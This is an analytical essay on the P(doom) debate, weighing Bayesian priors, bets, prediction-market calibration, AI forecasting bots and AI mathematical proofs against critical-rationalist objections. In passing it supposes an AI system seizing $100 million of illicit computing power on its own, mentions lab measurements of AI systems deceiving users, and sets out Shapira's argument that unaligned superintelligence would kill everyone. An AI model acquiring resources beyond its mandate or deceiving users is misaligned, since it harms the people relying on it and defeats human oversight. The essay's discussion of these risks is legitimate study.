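Shapira made up a puzzle to test the idea that good explanations are hard to vary. At a party, a drunk guest flips an ordinary-looking coin ten times and gets HHHTHTHHHT. He announces that this coin always produces exactly that sequence. His claim is hard to vary and has a lot of content, since one wrong flip would refute it. Yet everyone prefers the explanation that the coin is fair, which looks easy to vary because one could just as well say that the coin is weighted 60/40 or 70/30.

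When the guests asked for his prior, Shapira gave 97% to a fair coin and 3% to some sort of magic coin. Suppose a magic coin repeats one fixed sequence, and each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences is equally likely to be the one it repeats. HHHTHTHHHT then had a 1 in 1,024 chance with either kind of coin, so the ten flips leave the odds at 97 to 3. But they rule out 1,023 of the possible magic coins, so the probability of the drunk guest's claim rises from about 1 in 34,000 to 3%.

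An exact repeat, by contrast, has a 1 in 1,024 chance with a fair coin and is certain with this magic coin. If it happened, the odds of a fair coin against a magic one would become 97 to 3 × 1,024, and the probability of the magic coin would rise to about 97%.

The 70/30 coin shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior. The sequence has seven heads and three tails, so its probability with that coin is 0.7^7 × 0.3^3, or about 0.0022, which is about 2.3 times its probability with a fair coin. The flips are evidence for the weighted coin, but people still believe the coin is fair because they know heavily weighted coins are rare.

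Masrani's answer was to flip the coin again. He joked that a Bayesian would first spend six hours writing a 20-page blog post. This is good advice because, if the coin were fair, the next flip would disprove the claim half the time, and ten flips would disprove it 1,023 times out of 1,024. When Shapira ruled out another flip, the guests said the claim was implausible. Chugg reasoned that earlier flips don't affect later ones, so only the thrower's fingers could produce the sequence. Masrani rejected a magic thumb, telekinesis and a simulated universe as easy-to-vary stories.

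Shapira said he would call this background knowledge his prior. Chugg pointed out that Shapira had given reasons and then a number, while he and Masrani had given only reasons.

That is enough for a party trick, but the number matters if the sequence comes up again. Someone who gave the magic coin one chance in a million should raise it only to about 0.1% after one exact repeat, and would need a second repeat to reach just over 50%. Shapira should be nearly convinced after one repeat, and the word "implausible" doesn't distinguish the two positions. Critical rationalists also need a rule for when to stop believing the coin is fair, because a fair coin can produce any sequence, so no run of flips strictly refutes that belief. People can test many of the assumptions behind a prediction of doom, but they can't repeat the century the way they can repeat coin flips.

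### Bets and expected value

Shapira next imagined a trader at the party who offers to take bets on the coin, so that anyone who wants to bet has to name odds. He then asked Masrani and Chugg whether they would put up $10 against his $1,000 on either candidate in the coming presidential election between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Chugg said he would, and Masrani seemed willing too.

The expected value of a bet is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If p is the chance that the chosen candidate wins, this bet has an expected value of p × $1,000 − (1 − p) × $10, which is positive when p is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. Shapira argued that by accepting the bet, they had revealed a credence. They had, but very loosely, because someone happy to take either side has shown only that they give each candidate more than about a 1% chance of winning.

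Chugg saw that Shapira could get a tighter figure by reducing the $1,000 until Chugg refused. If Chugg would accept $15 but nothing lower, the break-even probability would be 10/25, or 40%. He didn't mind if Shapira called this expected value, as long as nobody confused it with what statisticians calculate from data. He added that people differ in how much they like betting and how much risk they will accept, so a refusal may show only that somebody dislikes gambling.

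Masrani compared expected value to the Pythagorean theorem, which is useful in some circumstances and not in others. He said that when people have no data, they multiply a made-up probability by a made-up utility, do this several times and add up the results, when they might as well make up the final answer. He is too dismissive, because splitting a guess into parts lets other people see which part they dispute. But he is right that the multiplication adds no knowledge. If two inputs could each be ten times too high, their product could be a hundred times too high.

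Masrani had also explained his willingness to bet by calling the election a "knife edge". Shapira pointed out that this implied the two results were about equally likely. Masrani replied that he was relying on polls, which are data. The bet therefore shows that the guests use something like probabilities where they already accept statistics, but not whether they should do so for AI doom.

A bet on doom has to pay the pessimist first, because he couldn't collect after the world ended. Shapira suggested that Masrani and Chugg give him $1,000 immediately and that he repay double, with interest, in 20 years. He thought there was about a 50% chance the world would have ended by then, so doubling the repayment would compensate them for the chance that they never get their money back. The terms imply a value for P(doom), though they also depend on whether the lenders trust Shapira to pay in 2044.

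### Probabilities that depend on a worldview

Some people accept most of Shapira's method but still distrust any single probability of doom. In 2026 a LessWrong contributor who supports quantifying uncertainty called such numbers "non-canonical". A canonical probability stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical even if none has ever happened, because ordinary observations of orbits lead astronomers towards the same estimate.

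With AI, people dispute the frameworks themselves. The contributor contrasted Yudkowsky, who expects a misaligned system to kill everyone, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If both views predict the same events up to the present, each new observation has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and people's probabilities hardly change. For example, if the evidence so far is 1.1 times as likely given doom as given no doom, a person who starts at 90% moves to about 91%, and one who starts at 10% moves to about 11%. This is a practical form of the problem of choosing a machine for Solomonoff induction, since a future that is simple to describe in one framework may be complicated in the other.

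A critic replied that everyday facts about algorithms, economics and geopolitics give an ideal reasoner more than enough evidence. The contributor answered that even a lot of evidence doesn't help unless it distinguishes between the rival views. This is mathematically correct, but whether today's evidence does so is an empirical question, and people who disagree about AI often expect different things from the next model. The contributor's own remedy depends on such differences. The contributor proposes that rivals agree in advance on an observable warning sign, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing power on its own, and on whether seeing it should raise or lower their estimates.

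Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, would instead ask experts for more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he imagines that you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Four sides could have stars, so its "plausibility" is 4/6, and the gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3.

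For AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability is the certainty of catastrophe divided by the two certainties combined. He applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. The groups could be 250 times apart and still have equally strong evidence for catastrophe:

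| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 |

These splits are hypothetical, because nobody had asked the groups how much they thought they didn't know. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that this will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

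One difficulty with the method is that its results depend on the rule used to combine experts' views. If one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, and another assigns 20% and 80%, one standard rule gives a belief and a plausibility of 4.2% each. Another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn also admits that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", and Masrani could complain that they now invent three numbers instead of one. But the additional numbers would show whether someone has strong evidence of safety or hardly any evidence at all, which P(doom) alone can't do.

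### Why Shapira still asks

Shapira later defended his favourite question more modestly, in reply to a LessWrong post that called P(doom) a dumb meme. The post criticised people for using the term without agreeing on its meaning. For example, someone who expects AI to kill 99.999% of humanity but leave a few thousand people alive may report a P(doom) of about zero.

Shapira granted that if nearly everyone's answer were between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But he said that more than a third of his guests fall outside that range, either because they dispute the basics of Bayesian epistemology or because they give a figure like 0.1%. He cited a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who answered above 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who answered below 0.1%. Shapira thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy. He estimated that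 the question yields only about one bit of useful information, as much as one yes-or-no answer, but he considered it a good place to start.

For the same reason, *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking employees of AI companies for their P(doom). An answer below 1% suggests discussing the basic arguments, and an answer of 80% suggests discussing what the employee should do. According to the essay, the number is much less useful between people who already know the arguments. Yudkowsky advises against using P(doom). In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a discussion of that advice, one participant thought it worth tracking a rough consensus on such questions, but warned against using them to form tribal camps.

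Sorting people in this way doesn't require their beliefs to obey the rules of probability. Masrani's ten-point scale could also sort them, and he had already told Shapira his position by comparing AI doom to the Rapture.

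## What the evidence shows about forecasting and about AI creating knowledge

Shapira's evidence that numerical probabilities are informative came from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 70 cents then amounts to a probability of 70%. He cited a check of past questions on Manifold, where users bet play money. Events that the market had put at about 70% happened about 68% of the time. This match between stated probabilities and frequencies is called calibration. Many of the questions resembled "Will Russia invade Ukraine?", for which nobody has a table of past cases.

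Masrani said this was possible for events up to about a year away, depending on the question. He said he could get excellent calibration by predicting that planes will fly next Christmas. Shapira replied that invasions are harder to predict than Christmas flights, and that the guests had conceded almost everything.

The guests had conceded more than Masrani admitted. If a market can produce useful probabilities for invasions, a lack of statistics doesn't by itself make a probability meaningless. They could still object to forecasts of distant events, and P(doom) is usually such a forecast.

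Chugg had a different objection, that the market price may be a probability nobody believes. If half the traders think an event 25% likely and the other half 75%, the price may settle at 50%. Shapira also acknowledged that no single Manifold user was as consistently well calibrated as the market. So the market's record is evidence for a method of pooling opinions, whereas Bayesian epistemology is about how each person should reason.

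Shapira said that if large markets kept giving different probabilities for the same event, even though traders could profit from the gap, he would take it as evidence against his view that such probabilities are meaningful. He said the markets on Trump and Harris were within about three points of each other.

### Forecasts beyond a year

Masrani's support for a precise one-year limit was weak. He relied on a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that he thought was about Manifold, and he wasn't sure whether it put the limit at one year or five.

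He also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified unusually accurate "superforecasters", as saying that forecasts beyond ten years are a fool's errand. Tetlock and Dan Gardner say something close to this in *Superforecasting* (2015), where they write that they know of no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and some lucky hits. Yet Tetlock later helped run a tournament on risks up to 2100. The median superforecaster there gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI and the median specialist gave 3%, but nobody can yet say which group was closer.

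Chugg thought people had exaggerated even the short-term record. He cited a review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than experts. By his account, the gap shrank to about 10% and lost statistical significance once they compared like with like. The experts were US intelligence analysts, and much of the original gap came from different ways of combining individual forecasts. This is a good reason to doubt that superforecasters beat professionals. But the analysts also gave probabilities, so the review doesn't show that probabilities are useless.

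### What a Brier score of 0.2 means

Chugg said that superforecasters typically have a Brier score of about 0.2, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. He equated a score of 0.2 with being right 60–65% of the time, which he thought unimpressive.

A Brier score doesn't determine how often a forecaster is right. Suppose a calibrated forecaster has confidence c in whichever answer seems more likely. The answer is right with probability c, so the expected score is:

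c × (1 − c)² + (1 − c) × c² = c × (1 − c)

If the forecaster is equally confident every time, a score of 0.2 requires c to be about 0.72, so the forecasts are right about 72% of the time. Another forecaster might be certain and right on a fifth of the questions and say 50% on the rest. The score is still 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, but this forecaster is right only 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% of the time. Every other calibrated forecaster with that score is right between 60% and 72% of the time, so Chugg's range covers less than half of the possible accuracies.

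Scores also depend on the questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench, a continuing test of human and AI forecasters. By the same calculation, a calibrated forecaster with a score of 0.081 would be right 84–91% of the time. ForecastBench uses different questions from the tournaments Chugg had in mind, so this doesn't mean that superforecasters have improved since those tournaments.

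Chugg said he would start to consider his view refuted if superforecasters' accuracy kept rising, to 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%. Shapira objected that some questions are chaotic, and that even an excellent forecaster might do little better than chance on a hundred problems about three bodies pulling on one another in space. Chugg answered that this was his point, since probability is the wrong tool for what nobody can know. Shapira thought it unfair to demand something logically impossible.

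The guests then proposed another test, calibration across more and more kinds of event, from the weather to exam results. Masrani expected accuracy to rise with calibration, but it doesn't have to. Someone who says 90% and is right 60% of the time can become calibrated by saying 60%, and will be right as often as before. Shapira suggested checking calibration only on forecasts above 70% or below 30%, which would at least exclude people who always say 50%. A fairer test would give everyone the same questions and compare their scores, as forecasting tournaments do.

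### Why a market on extinction can't work

Masrani asked how the markets priced doom itself. He remembered a figure of about 3% or 5%, well below Shapira's estimate, and accused Shapira of trusting markets except when their prices differed from his own view.

Shapira answered that such a market gives traders no reason to be accurate. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2100. Someone who thinks this is 50% likely would normally pay up to 50 cents for it, and someone who thinks it is 90% likely would pay up to 90 cents. But both should pay nothing, because they would be dead when the contract paid out. Masrani suggested that traders could sell early if the price rose. Shapira replied that the next buyer would face the same problem and would need to find another buyer, as in a Ponzi scheme.

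Shapira is right, and his objection applies to any contract that pays only when nobody can collect, whatever the price. But it also means he can't use a market to support his own 50%. When Chugg asked why anyone should then trust that figure, Shapira said that it came from Bayesian reasoning and that the calibration of markets showed how strong such reasoning was. He was using a record built by thousands of traders, on questions that were soon settled, to support one person's estimate on a question that may never be settled.

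### AI forecasters

Shapira had another reason for bringing up markets. He sees their accuracy as a lower bound on what a single AI could achieve, since it could run many copies of itself and pool their conclusions. In November 2024 this was speculation. The website Metaculus has since tested it by comparing a team of the best forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores, where 0 would mean that the teams did equally well:

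| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 93.5% of the time. Human professionals still took the top four individual places. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, hobbyists rather than large companies built seven of the ten best bots in the spring.

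Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. An AI came third in the spring, behind two people. The contest had about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called it a statistical dead heat. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that AI systems took the top two places in September. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he changed his mind, partly because the models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. He works with Preseen, the company behind the AI that came third.

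The evidence from ForecastBench is less direct. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* was published in July 2026, but the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with superforecasters' performance at one point in the past, when they worked largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges the weakness and planned to collect new human predictions in autumn 2026.

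None of this shows that an AI can beat a market. *The Copier Line* examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench who had seen the market price before answering. It found that 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and none demonstrably beat it. Pooling more bots doesn't always help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best. That team combined different bots rather than copies of one good bot, so Shapira may still be right, but for now market accuracy looks more like a goal for AI than a minimum we can expect from it.

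### From good forecasts to P(doom)

A forecaster who is calibrated on elections has shown skill at questions with short horizons, similar past events and regular feedback. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that P(doom) has none of these, so a good record on other questions is no evidence that a forecaster can estimate it. The essay contrasts P(doom) with COVID forecasts, which epidemiologists made by putting hospital data into models and could check against actual deaths. Researchers can measure in a laboratory how often an AI system deceives its users, but they have no tested model for converting that rate into a probability of extinction.

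The essay goes too far when it asks what outcome could show that a P(doom) of 30% was wrong, because no single outcome could show that a 30% chance of rain was wrong either. Meteorologists can check many rain forecasts together, but nobody would be left after extinction to check P(doom). It is therefore fair to call P(doom) untested, but not meaningless, because people can still test the claims about AI on which it rests.

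Forecasts about those claims have recently done badly. In Tetlock's tournament on long-run risks, superforecasters and specialists both underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters more so. In 2025 de Neufville still doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but within a year they were solving open problems in mathematics.

This weakens any argument that superforecasters' low P(doom) should reassure people, because the specialists were more reliable on the relevant subject. But it doesn't show that doom is likely, since faster progress could also bring better safety research. It also somewhat supports the guests' view that the growth of knowledge is especially hard to predict.

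### Predicting what nobody knows yet

Popper turned that view into an argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

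In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, a claim to know what nobody can know yet. He points out that people in 1900 hadn't thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, so they couldn't have assigned them probabilities, even low ones. On this view, an astronomer who forecasts an eclipse is making a prediction, while Ord is making a prophecy when he gives the chance of an AI catastrophe this century.

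The argument holds for the content of discoveries, but it doesn't rule out every prediction about their effects. Yudkowsky has long used the example of a weak chess player facing a master. The weak player can't predict the master's moves, because then he could play as well as the master, but he can confidently predict that he will lose. Someone could likewise expect a far more capable AI to achieve its goals without knowing how it would do so.

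Popper's argument also weakens Masrani's belief that humanity's bridge is solid. If nobody can foresee the next century's discoveries, nobody can know that they will keep the bridge standing. Deutsch would reply that, with the right knowledge, people can solve any problem that the laws of physics allow them to solve. That is a reason to try, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find the knowledge in time.

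### Shapira's argument for doom

Shapira made a three-part argument at a conference in June 2026, recorded as *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity* (2026). He claims that artificial superintelligence with "godlike" abilities is coming soon, that people won't give the first such systems goals compatible with human welfare (known as alignment), and that the outcome would be lethal even if they did.

The third step is a fallback. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving, that it has a 60% chance of being unaligned, in which case it kills everyone, and that an aligned one still leads to disaster 20% of the time. The probability of doom is then 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 54%. If the first figure is 8%, the probability falls to about 5%, so the result depends heavily on whether AI can become that powerful.

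The guests spent much of the second debate on this question. My Podcast Data lists 26 minutes on knowledge creation and 18 on stand-up comedy as a test for AI, but has no transcript. In the first debate, Masrani called superintelligence "science fiction nonsense", but he worried about autonomous weapons and facial recognition. He also asked Shapira to explain the argument from the beginning, in case he had missed something.

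Deutsch answers each step more fully in his own writings. He thinks that nobody will build a machine that creates explanations until somebody understands how people do it, so making existing programs more powerful won't be enough. If people are universal explainers, a machine could think faster and remember more than they do, but it couldn't understand anything that they couldn't in principle understand too. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that a truly creative machine would be a person, and that trying to control its thoughts would be wrong and dangerous.

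Even if universality means that an AI can understand nothing beyond human reach, one that works ten thousand times faster than people could still win most conflicts with them. Shapira's argument depends on AI having a large practical advantage, which doesn't require a different kind of intelligence.

### AI and mathematical proof

In January 2024, Masrani and Chugg were already considering whether current AI can create knowledge. Whether theorem proving counts as creativity was discussed in an episode of their podcast, Increments, that month, according to My Podcast Data. In the debate with Shapira that November, Chugg said the hard part of a proof is coming up with it.

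AI systems now do that part. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Shapira publicly asked Deutsch whether the result was new knowledge, then discussed it in *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*. A chapter title in that episode gives Deutsch's response as "Amazing", which doesn't settle whether he thinks the model created an explanation.

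The following month, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) reported a test of several AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research. Referees graded the answers. Lauren Williams, one of the mathematicians involved, told the Faculty of Arts and Sciences publication Harvard FAS that a few correct solutions used significantly different proofs from the human ones. Other answers were wrong, and some were correct but followed published work so closely, without citing it, that a journal would have rejected them for plagiarism.

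Harvard FAS adds that some of the correct answers were so strange or clunky that a mathematician took hours to decipher them. A proof can therefore be correct without giving its readers much of the understanding that Deutsch wants from an explanation.

A follower of Deutsch can't plausibly say that these systems only repeat what people have written, because a few of their proofs were new. But he could say that people posed the problems and decided that they mattered, and he could ask where the main idea of each proof came from. Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that good output doesn't show whether a program created the knowledge in that output or received it from its makers, and that only an explanation of how the program works can settle this. The question is practical because some of the First Proof answers contained uncited borrowing, so a correct proof may owe its main idea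 to somebody else.

He could add that a proof isn't an explanation of the physical world. A computer can check a proof line by line, while a theory like general relativity needed somebody to notice a problem, guess at an unseen cause and find a way to test it. This distinction is real, but it supports his position less than it did in 2024, and Chugg's own example of creativity was a mathematician looking for a proof.

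The distinction also matters less for the danger than for philosophy, because a system that can find flaws in software or design a pathogen could do great harm whether or not Deutsch would call it creative. The proofs therefore make the first step of Shapira's argument more plausible, but they provide no evidence about what goals such a system would have or whether people could control it.
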